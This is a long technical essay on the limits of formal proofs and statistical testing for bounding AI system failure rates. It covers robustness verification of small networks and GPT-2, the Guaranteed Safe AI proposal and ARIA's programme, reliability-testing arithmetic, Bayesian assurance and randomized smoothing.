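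A proof of this kind is global, meaning that it holds throughout a region that the engineer chose for what it represents in flight. It covers every encounter within that region, whether or not the encounter resembles one in a test set. A local property holds only near a chosen example.

The network's surroundings are harder to bound than the network itself. A proof that the network never advises a hard left turn in certain encounters doesn't show that the two aircraft will miss each other. Proving that requires equations for how both aircraft move and limits on how sharply the other one can turn, how wrong the sensors can be and how long the pilot takes to react. Aeronautical engineers can write all of this down, which is unusual. If the other pilot turns more sharply than the assumed limit, the proof no longer applies.

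### Why proofs around test images don't cover new ones

An image classifier has trouble meeting the first condition because nobody has a formula that decides from pixel values whether a picture shows a handwritten 7. If such a formula existed, there would be no need to train a network. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) proves local robustness for small image classifiers that use attention, in which a network weighs the parts of its input against one another. Its verifier computes the exact worst case of one step in attention that earlier tools only approximated. At ε = 0.03, this raised the share of correctly classified test images proved robust from 20.3% to 77.8% on a model that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. The share was 1.2% at the same ε on a model for all ten digits.

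Even proving a network robust around 100% of the test images would guarantee nothing about the next image, because the network could still be wrong about every digit image outside the boxes covered by the proofs. For images of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a box with ε = 0.03 around one image contains at most 0.06⁷⁸⁴ of all possible images, or about one part in 10⁹⁵⁸. Ten thousand such boxes contain at most about one part in 10⁹⁵⁴. Most possible images are noise, so this figure exaggerates the problem, but shifting a test image sideways by a single pixel is usually enough to take it out of its box, because dark pixels become light and light ones dark along the edges of the pen stroke.

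Confidence that the network is robust around new images has to come from sampling. If the test images are a random draw from those the system will receive in service, the share of them with a robustness proof estimates the share of future images around which the network is robust. Although robustness is proved for individual test images, this estimate is statistical and depends on the operational profile, as other statistical estimates do.

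The engineer cannot require that any two images within ε of each other get the same class, because every classifier that uses more than one class violates this property. If we change an image that the network classifies as a 1 into one that it classifies as a 7, in steps smaller than ε, the class has to change at some step. A workable global version of robustness has to exempt images near a boundary between classes, for example by letting the network decline to answer there.

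Another option is to compute a certificate for each image as it arrives. This would be quick given a limit K, valid for all images, on how much the difference between two class scores can change per unit of distance between images. If the winning class leads by m, no image closer than m/K can get a different class. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, explain why this works poorly for transformers, the attention-based networks behind chat models. The limits compound from layer to layer and become very pessimistic. Training the network to keep K small lowers accuracy and still yields only tiny certified distances. The certificate also shows only that the answer is stable, so a 7 that the network misreads as a 1 by a wide margin can have a large certified distance.

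### Driving from a camera

For a car that steers by camera, the requirement not to hit a pedestrian is easy to state in terms of the world. But the network receives pixels, so a verifier needs the set of all images the camera could deliver with a pedestrian ahead. Ranges of pixel values can't describe that set, because ranges wide enough to include every such image would include nearly every other image too.

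An engineer could instead describe scenes by their contents, such as the pedestrian's position, the clothing and the light, and use a graphics program to turn each description into an image. The proof would then cover only the images that the program can produce, which would not include a pedestrian carrying a mattress unless someone had thought to add that case.

Size is also a problem, because a single high-definition colour frame has about 6 million values, some 40 times as many as the largest input in the 2025 competition. The surroundings include other drivers, whose behaviour doesn't follow equations of motion the way an aircraft's does. An engineer may be able to prove that the planning software brakes in time if it receives a correct list of nearby objects, but would still have to measure whether the list is correct.

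### "Harmless" and the number of possible prompts

A chat model fails the first condition for harmlessness, the property people care about most. A formal definition of harmlessness would have to determine whether every possible answer to every prompt is acceptable, which depends on facts that are not in the text. A table of lethal drug doses is ordinary reference material for a nurse and dangerous for someone in a crisis, and both might type the same question. People also disagree about cases even when they know all the facts.

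Precise substitutes for "harmless" exist, but each specifies a different property. A list of forbidden phrases is precise, but a paraphrase can evade it. A second network that labels answers as harmful or harmless is also precise, since it is a fixed function. A proof could then show at most that the chat model never produces an answer the second network would flag, and every mistake of the second network would become part of the specification. Narrower properties can be stated formally, for example that the output is a valid date or that it never contains a given password. Proving these about the model itself is usually unnecessary, because a simple output filter can enforce them.

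Even for one of these narrow properties, the size of the input set can make a bound hard to prove. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, strings of ten tokens. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a sound verifier that can only send the model inputs and read its outputs may have to try every string.

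Suppose a verifier that can only query a model declares the property proved with one string untried. Another model could give the same answers on every string the verifier tried and a forbidden answer on the one it left out. The verifier would wrongly declare the property proved for that model too. Trying every string of ten tokens, the length of a short sentence, would take 10⁴⁷ queries, or about 3 × 10³⁰ years at a billion queries a second.

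A verifier can avoid checking every string individually if the domain has a suitable structure. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a domain that is a regular language, a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. If the language model were also a finite-state machine, the verifier could run the two machines side by side and check every combination of their states. If one had ten states and the other had 1,000, there would be at most 10,000 combinations to check, even if the domain contained infinitely many strings.

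Transformers are not finite-state machines, so Agarwal and colleagues give a procedure for approximating a single attention layer by a weighted automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a number on each transition. The procedure builds a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. Each entry is the layer's output on the row's string followed by the column's string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of only two, the table has about 2.5 billion rows, as many columns, and about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. They acknowledge that they have not tried the approach on real transformers because of such computing demands.

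### What researchers proved about transformers in 2026

The black-box limit doesn't apply to a verifier with access to the weights, and several groups have used this access to prove properties of language models. Most of these models are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is orders of magnitude smaller than current chat models.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proves a property of the outputs of a transformer about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on a very small task, choosing between a single and a double closing quotation mark. Somani first searched the trained network for a circuit, a subset of its connections that can do the task on its own. The best small circuit got 511 of 512 new prompts right. For the almost identical task of choosing a closing bracket, the only circuit that was right on every new prompt contained all 144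 of the network's attention heads, the units that carry out attention.

Somani therefore built a circuit that would be easy to verify by removing the network's normalisation steps, replacing the learned attention pattern of selected heads with short programs, and retraining only those heads' remaining weights. The final circuit has three connections and one program head. In a check that took 67 seconds, Somani proved that the circuit chooses the right mark on 1,280 listed prompts, and that it still does if every number in the vector just before the output shifts by up to 0.01.

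Somani grants that running the circuit on the 1,280 prompts would have settled the first part without a proof. The second part needs a proof because it covers infinitely many vectors. The proof compares only the two quotation marks, so it leaves open whether the model would rank some third token above both. It applies to the rebuilt circuit, in exact fractions, and does not cover the original network or prompts outside the list. Somani reports a counterexample from outside the list. The complete model also has another route to the answer, since it still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with the program heads switched off.

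Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, mostly prove properties of attention heads in trained models, without changing the models. A typical certificate shows that a head keeps giving the most weight to the same token, its target, under every small change to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. For two heads of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had put in the same category, the results differed sharply. Under changes of up to 0.0005, they proved that one head kept its target on all 60 test sentences, but could prove this for the other on only one sentence.

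However, the input sets are tiny. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a set of that size contains only one sentence that a user could type. The other points in the set don't correspond to any text.

Zhang and colleagues' results for deeper layers also rest partly on measurement. Their method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and has to allow for the error this introduces. A provable limit on that error exists, but the reported runs instead use the largest error found by sampling, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Zhang and colleagues call the certificates sound, and attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials, but a sampled maximum is not a proved limit, even with the safety factor. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking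 about 45 minutes per sample, while attacks failed to break 90.9%. Many of the cases that were neither certified nor broken may still be robust.

A result about single attention heads helps to explain why progress is slow. A head scores each token by multiplying a query, computed from the attending token, by a key, computed from the token being scored. Ataei proves in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) that if both the query and the key can vary over ranges, finding the head's worst-case output is NP-hard even with only two tokens. If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be found in polynomial time. Finding it is also tractable for any query if the input set is a list of permitted token substitutions, which is closer to what users and attackers can do than a continuous range. On the heads of GPT-2 small, Ataei's bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than CROWN's.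 Each bound covers only changes to the numbers entering a single head, and nobody has yet combined these bounds into one on a whole model's output.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

All this work concerns what can be proved about an existing design. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose instead that developers build systems that come with a guarantee. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out.

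The world model has to include every future effect of the system that matters to the specification. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres a second must be able to stop within 30 metres. If the brakes slow it by 8 metres a second every second, it stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres, and the proof succeeds. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres a second every second, and it would then need 100 metres. The proof is still correct for the world model it used, but that model left out ice.

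Dalrymple and colleagues ask for conservative overestimates where they are feasible. In the example, the engineer would allow for any braking rate from 2 to 8. The requirement then fails at 20 metres a second, so the car has to slow down to 11. A cautious world model prevents false admissions but causes false refusals. If the world model instead gives ice a probability of one in a thousand journeys, the engineer can prove that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand. That limit is only as reliable as the probability given for ice, which somebody has to measure.

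The second premise is that everything the specification permits is acceptable. This is easy to satisfy for the stopping distance. For a general assistant, it again requires defining "harmless", this time in terms of effects instead of text. Effects are closer to what people care about, but the world model then has to predict what users will do with an answer.

The third premise is that a verifier can finish the proof. This is more plausible than the GPT-2 results suggest, because a developer can choose a design that is easy to verify and use AI to search for the proof. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof if a small, reliable program can check the proof. A further premise is that the running system is the one described in the proof and that the world behaves as the proof's model allows.

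### Objections to modelling the world

The sharpest disagreement is about the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of symbolic rules. Dickson argues that even with such rules, a prover would lack accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published online by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes a similar argument about biology. Proving that a molecule or an organism is harmless would require quantum chemistry and knowledge of what unknown parts of the human genome do. The speaker compares this requirement to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

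*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies in part that the world model needn't be complete, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the use. This is a good answer for a controller that must keep the pressure in a tank below a limit, because a few conservative equations are enough. It is a weak answer for an assistant that must never help create a pathogen, because a conservative model would have to treat every biological answer it cannot analyse as possibly dangerous, and the system would refuse to give most of them.

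Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof of anything that holds in every model of a set of first-order axioms, but it sets no limit on the length of the proof. Some defenders of proved bounds cite the theorem to argue that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists and the task is to find it. For that argument, the axioms would have to describe the world, and Dickson says nobody has such a description.

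Defenders also expect AI to make mathematics much less work, so they consider the rarity of formal proofs in today's engineering a poor guide to what will be feasible. They may well be right that proofs will take less work, which would relax the third condition, on the size of the network. But that wouldn't supply missing facts about cells or settle what counts as harm.

A different defence is to replace the network. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, describes an automated tool that examines a network trained to add numbers and writes Python code for the algorithm the network has learned. The team then translates the code into Dafny, a language for verified programs, and proves that it adds any numbers correctly, including ones far outside the training set. Correct addition is a global property with an exact specification. The proof is about the program, so the program should go into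 service rather than the network. The speaker calls the example a toy, and it's unclear how much of a chat model's behaviour such a translation would preserve.

The same speaker wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids selling drugs without them. But the bounds on drugs come from clinical trials, so the comparison supports requiring numbers more than requiring proofs.

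### The British programme changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, has backed the idea with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to demonstrate advanced AI doing useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifiable "gatekeeper".

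ARIA has since given up much of that plan. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities the award would have funded would soon arrive anyway. He had also expected to choose none of the applicants.

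The programme then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity its main field. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this proved wrong. Nora Ammann took over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million has gone into open-source tools that AI agents can use to write formal models and proofs.

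ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is due to end in late 2027. In a later version of the programme's page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties, and a separate team attacks each product. The current round closes on 31 October 2026.

Most effort now goes into using AI to prove properties of ordinary software, which meets the five conditions far better than a learned system does. Ordinary software has explicit rules, and a property such as "never writes outside its own memory" can be stated exactly. Ammann cites a precedent, an American defence programme in which verified software withstood sustained attack on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

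Ammann still hopes to cover neural networks that control physical equipment, but concedes that it may not be possible to prove directly that a network keeps a power grid stable. The thesis favours certificates such as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns each state of the system a number, rather like its energy, that falls at every step until the system settles. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check. A trained network can supply the candidate, but checking it still relies on equations for the grid.

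ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, so the change is not a finding that the original idea cannot work. But the programme will no longer provide the large demonstration of gatekeepers it had planned.

### Questions to ask before looking for a proof

A hard bound on a system's behaviour in service requires a "yes" to each question in the table. The fourth question does not apply if the property concerns only the system's output. If the answer to the second is "no", proofs may still cover part of the operating domain, and the decision-maker then needs measurements for the rest.

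| Question | Yes, for example | No, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the property have a formal statement? | A hard left turn never gets the lowest score | The answer is harmless |
| Is there a short description of all the inputs the system will meet? | Ranges for distance, bearing, heading and speeds | All camera images with a pedestrian ahead |
| Does a verifier finish on a network of this size and type? | ACAS Xu, with 300 neurons | A current chat model |
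| Can someone model the surroundings and bound the model's errors? | The motion of two aircraft | The effects of a new molecule on the body |
| Is the proof about the version that will run? | The same weights, with rounding included | A rebuilt circuit in place of the original network |

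## What a test record can establish

Without a proof, the decision-maker has to infer a failure rate from tests. The lowest rate the tests can support depends mostly on how many are run, and meeting a strict requirement can take far more tests than anyone could run.

### Tests without a failure

A system that fails each test independently with probability p passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is no more than α, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can claim, with confidence 1 − α, that the failure rate is at most p. This requires at least ln α / ln(1 − p) tests.

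> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's probability of failure per test is at most p takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) tests without a failure. For small p this is roughly 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. A limit of one failure in a thousand takes 2,995 clean tests, and one in a million takes about 3 million. Raising the confidence to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6, so it takes about 1.5 times as many tests, while a limit ten times lower takes about ten times as many.

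These counts hold only if the tests are drawn from the operational profile, are independent, and can be reliably judged as passed or failed. Tests can easily fail to be independent. Suppose 3,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios, each in 30 slightly different wordings, and the system handles either every wording of a scenario or none. The tester then has effectively 100 tests, so a clean record supports an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate, thirty times the 0.1% she might have claimed.

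*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) derives limits for test records with no failures without assuming that the tests are independent. It includes the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how far wrongly assuming independence can make a supposedly cautious claim too optimistic, and when it does little harm.

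Engineers call whatever judges a test's outcome the oracle. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, 2,995 tests without a reported failure support a limit on the failure rate of one in 500 instead of one in a thousand. For a chat model, the oracle is usually a person or another model, and measuring its error rate takes further work. The limit also no longer applies if conditions in service drift from those in the tests.

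### When some tests fail

If k of the n tests fail, the upper limit is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly α. Writing C(n, i) for the number of ways to pick i tests out of n, it is the p that solves

> Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summing over i from 0 to k

Statisticians call this the exact binomial limit. For k = 0, it reduces to the formula for a clean record. A limit of one in a thousand requires 2,995 tests with no failures, 4,742 with one failure, and about 6,300 with two.

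An admission rule that ignores this calculation can admit systems it should reject. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate of at most 25%, and the system fails 18 tests out of 100. A rule that compares the observed 18% with 25% admits it. But a system with a true failure rate of exactly 25% would produce 18 or fewer failures in 6.3% of such trials, so the record does not rule out 25% at 95% confidence. The exact upper limit is 25.5%, slightly above the requirement, so the rule should reject the system, although it could have admitted it with 17 failures.

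Comparing the observed failure rate directly with a 25% threshold gives 100 tests the same weight as 10,000. A system that fails fewer than 25 of 100 tests is admitted, but a system with a true failure rate of 30% would pass about 11% of the time. If a system fails 180 of 1,000 tests, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 20%. This is below the threshold, so admission would be justified.

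*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes an invented example with the same two numbers. An organisation accepts an AI system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. The binomial limit doesn't apply to the 0.18, because it is a score from "testing and field data" and not a share of failed tests. Still, the example makes no allowance for error in the score, although Lee and colleagues ask for confidence bounds elsewhere in the paper.

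In Lee and colleagues' case study, an AI model replaces one of two human reviewers of government tenders, and the organisation will tolerate inconsistent reviews in up to 5% of cases. On 200 synthetic tenders, the measured rate of inconsistency was 2.8% for pairs with an AI reviewer and 3.0% for all-human pairs. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse. If each tender counted once, 2.8% would be five or six tenders, and the upper confidence limit would be 5.2% or 5.8%, above the 5% threshold. They report using confidence intervals, which may draw on several scores per tender, but scores for the same tender are unlikely to be independent.

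### Deciding while the tests are running

Suppose a tester plans 2,995 tests, sees one failure, and extends the run to 4,742 tests, the number required when one failure is allowed. A system with a true failure rate of one in a thousand can now pass with no failures in the first 2,995 tests, or with one failure there and none in the extension. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, so the tester's confidence is a little over 92% instead of 95%, and further extensions would lower it more.

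During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that lets a tester decide after any trial while keeping the risk of error under control. The tester names a failure rate that is good enough, say one in 10,000, and one that is unacceptable, say one in 1,000. She also chooses the risk of false admission (consumer's risk) and the risk of false refusal (producer's risk), say 5% each.

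After each test, she divides the probability of the record so far at the unacceptable failure rate by its probability at the good rate. Each pass multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.9999, which is just under 1, and each failure multiplies it by 10. She keeps testing until the ratio either falls to 1/19, when she admits the system, or reaches 19, when she refuses it. The thresholds come from 0.95/0.05, which is 19.

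Under Wald's test, a system with no failures is admitted after 3,270 tests. One failure raises that to 5,828, and a second failure within the first 1,846 tests leads to refusal. A fixed-length plan with the same two risks takes about 6,300 tests and allows two failures. The good system has a 72% chance of being admitted after 3,270 tests under Wald's test. But no stopping rule that limits false admission to 5% can guarantee admission after fewer than 2,995 clean tests, so sequential testing doesn't avoid the 3/p rule.

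### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA applied this arithmetic to software that must almost never fail. Their example system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour mission, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for that failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single unit and 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel. They say that cost rarely allows more than ten units.

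Even these times are too short for an admission decision, since a single failure gives a very rough estimate. To show at 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, the 10,000 units would have to run for about 340 years without failure.

The requirement is not absurd, because even at one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). An aircraft also has many systems that could fail this way. The same arithmetic explains why the test mileage for automated cars is so high.

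Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service and can be tested quickly. A flight controller receives ten inputs a second, or 360,000 during a ten-hour mission, and nearly all missions must pass without an error. A system that receives one input a month will probably receive none in ten hours, so it can fail on a much larger share of its inputs and still meet the requirement. The table gives the expected time to the first failure if each test takes a tenth of a second.

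| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Butler and Finelli consider these figures optimistic. Slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. An engineer also can't choose how often the system receives inputs. But the exception is useful for emergency shutdown systems, which act only when something else has gone wrong.

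### Repairs and voting

Developers usually fix a fault when a test exposes it, then continue testing. Reliability growth models use the lengthening gaps between failures to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program whose failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

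Progress in debugging slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In test data from a command-and-control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run of tests without failure would give confidence that it hadn't.

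Voting among several versions of a program can produce a very low calculated failure rate. If three teams each write a version that fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. Testers would have to show that the failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli argue that this takes as much testing as the original requirement. In their example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Joint failures could be a thousand times as frequent as independence implies, and a hundred years of testing would most likely still show none.

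Experiments give good reason to doubt that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by the fact that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. A vote among several trained models has the same weakness, particularly if they learned from much the same data.

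### What other evidence adds

Assessors rarely have only a test record. They also know something about who built the system and how, and Littlewood and Strigini ask how much this adds. They use Bayesian inference, in which the assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. For a particular prior meant to express complete ignorance, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure survives a further t hours with probability

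> t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Judged on its test record alone, a system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours.

A developer's history gives only limited assurance about a new product. Suppose a development method has met its reliability target in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor began with no opinion about it. The probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the new product misses its target. The calculation assumes that the new product is comparable to the old ones, and that the old ones met their targets, which nobody could test directly.

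A proof can help too, as far as its assumptions hold. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a good history followed by a long failure-free test supports a stronger claim than either alone, but not dramatically stronger. Someone who is willing to test for only a thousand hours but needs an even chance of a million failure-free hours more or less has to believe the system is that reliable before she starts.

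*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that *IEC 61508*, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level but also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

Later writers often cited the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In a short retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reply that they never set one. An assessor can support a claim at a given level of confidence, and the feasible combinations of claim and confidence depend on the system and the evidence. The limits for a reactor protection program of a few lines are very different from those for a national air traffic control system.

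The limits of testing also change. By 2011 cheap computers had made it possible to run very large numbers of simulated tests, and the main doubt had shifted from the number of tests to whether the simulator and the oracle were right. When a system still cannot be shown to meet a requirement, Littlewood and Strigini think the honest options are to deploy it while stating openly that confidence is limited, to relax the requirement through a public decision about risk, or not to deploy it.

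### When the prior does the work

The software that shuts down the British nuclear reactor Sizewell B in an emergency was meant to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that experts in the early 1990s could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system stood behind the software. The regulators accepted that figure based on the quality of the development process and extensive analysis of the code. Extensive statistical testing, done only after licensing, supported the figure.

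Bishop and colleagues require 4,602 failure-free demands to show a failure rate of no more than one in a thousand at 99% confidence. The formula for failure-free records gives 4,603. The counts differ because Bishop and colleagues give a probability for this particular system, a 1% chance that its failure rate exceeds one in a thousand, and calculating that probability requires a prior. Their count matches a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely. This prior changes the count by only one demand, but other priors can change it greatly.

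Experts seldom know enough to state a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the method Bishop and colleagues use, the expert makes a single statement and the assessor assumes the worst prior consistent with it. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The worst prior puts the 99% exactly at 0.0005 and the remaining 1% on a system that always fails. The next demand then fails with probability

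> 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

The expert's 1% of doubt accounts for nearly all of this. Fifty demands without a failure rule out a system that always fails, and the worst case drops to 0.00057.

One objection is that fifty tests cannot establish so low a probability of failure. After fifty tests without a failure, someone who began with every failure rate equally likely would put the probability of failure on the next demand at 1/52, or about 1.9%, more than thirty times the expert's figure. Both assessors have the same test record, so the difference comes entirely from the expert's initial 99% confidence. Conservative inference usefully makes this dependence on the prior explicit, but it cannot ensure that the prior is correct.

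The method's worst-case figure never falls below 0.0005, however many failure-free demands follow, because the worst prior gives no probability to lower values. Bishop and colleagues avoid this limit by letting the expert assign some probability to the program having no faults. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) define this "perfection" as never failing in a specific operating environment.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show that this one probability is enough for a prediction. Call it P, and suppose that a faulty program would fail each demand with probability q. After m clean demands, the probability of m more is

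> [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)²ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵐ]

Nobody knows q, so the assessor uses the value that makes the result smallest. This value is intermediate, because a program that failed almost every time would already have failed in testing, and one that almost never failed would probably survive the next m demands.

When a fleet of cars has run for a year without a software failure, the worst-case chance of another such year depends on P, the probability assigned before that year that the software cannot fail. If P is 50%, the chance is at least 83%, provided the fleet and its use stay the same. With the same record, the minimum is 97% if P is 90%, 48% if P is 10%, and zero if P is zero.

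The conclusion therefore depends on P, the probability that the software has no faults, and Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that P is hard to estimate. People judge probabilities well when they get quick and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but an expert on critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates. A record of earlier fault-free products would help, but nobody can be certain that those products had no faults.

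This approach does not work for most learned systems, because a single known failure inside the operating domain sets P to zero. An image classifier that gets 99% of its test images right has already failed on the other 1%. The expert can still state a belief about the failure rate itself, but little experience supports such a belief for a new kind of model, and the assessor would do better to rely on the number of tests.

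### A proposal to certify AI by sampling

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to admit AI systems based on a statistical limit on their failure rate. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require high-risk systems to be acceptably safe without giving a number for "acceptable". Under their procedure, a public authority first fixes an acceptable failure probability δ and a domain ε, the range of variation in the input that the system must tolerate. Then, without needing access to the weights, the developer or an auditor samples the system's behaviour, computes an upper bound on its failure rate, and certifies the system if the bound is no higher than δ.

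The first stage is more persuasive. If the authority fixes δ and ε in public before testing begins, the developer can't adjust the standard to suit the result, and anyone who repeats the test can show that a certificate was wrong. A materially updated system has to go through the sampling again.

The second stage uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes one input, generates random variations of it within ε, and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong class for each variation. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them if necessary, and uses the fitted curve to calculate how often that confidence would cross a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs that the network classifies correctly, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error of that average.

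Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's emergency braking camera. They set δ at one in a billion per operating hour, the figure used in aviation, and divide it among glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise. They present this as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate.

The accuracy figures come from earlier experiments. On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours. On language models given sentences with random typing errors, the scores often failed the check for a normal distribution, though two estimates came within 0.2 percentage points of the exact figures.

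None of this supports a limit of one in a billion. If "within 1%" means one percentage point, as it does in the language-model comparison, the possible error is ten million times that limit. On a normal curve, a probability of one in a billion also corresponds to about six standard deviations from the mean. A sample of a thousand seldom reaches much beyond three, so the check on the distribution gives the auditor almost no evidence that the curve still fits at six.

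Hoeffding's inequality is even more restrictive. To keep the sampling error of the average below t with confidence 1 − α, it requires

> n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2t²)

With δ as a rate per image and t at one in a billion, Hoeffding's bound requires an n of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images for 99% confidence, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. The formula for clean records would require about 4.6 billion. No system could be admitted under Hoeffding's bound at this δ. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bound is very conservative and could force developers to abandon safe models.

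The certificate also covers less than its name suggests. Because gRoMA starts from correctly classified images, a pedestrian whom the network misses in perfect conditions doesn't count as a failure. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside ε. If the scores don't follow a normal distribution, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing ε until they do, or checking every input in a small domain. Narrowing ε restores the guarantee only for a smaller range of inputs, chosen because the method works there.

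A looser δ makes the sampling practical. For a limit of 1% at 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 23,000 images, provided the estimated failure rate is close to zero. The auditor would still have to trust the normal curve, and would need a separate test for images that the network gets wrong even when they are undisturbed.

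## Guarantees that combine proof and sampling

Levy and Perl's auditor has to assume that a network's scores follow a normal curve. Randomized smoothing also relies on a normal curve, but the engineer generates the noise from it herself, so she knows the distribution exactly. A theorem then turns one estimated number into a guarantee about a given image.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. Given an image x, g returns the class that f outputs most often for noisy copies of x, each made by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value.

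Let p be the probability that f puts a noisy copy in the winning class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p is above one half, g gives the same class to every image whose distance from x is less than

> R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

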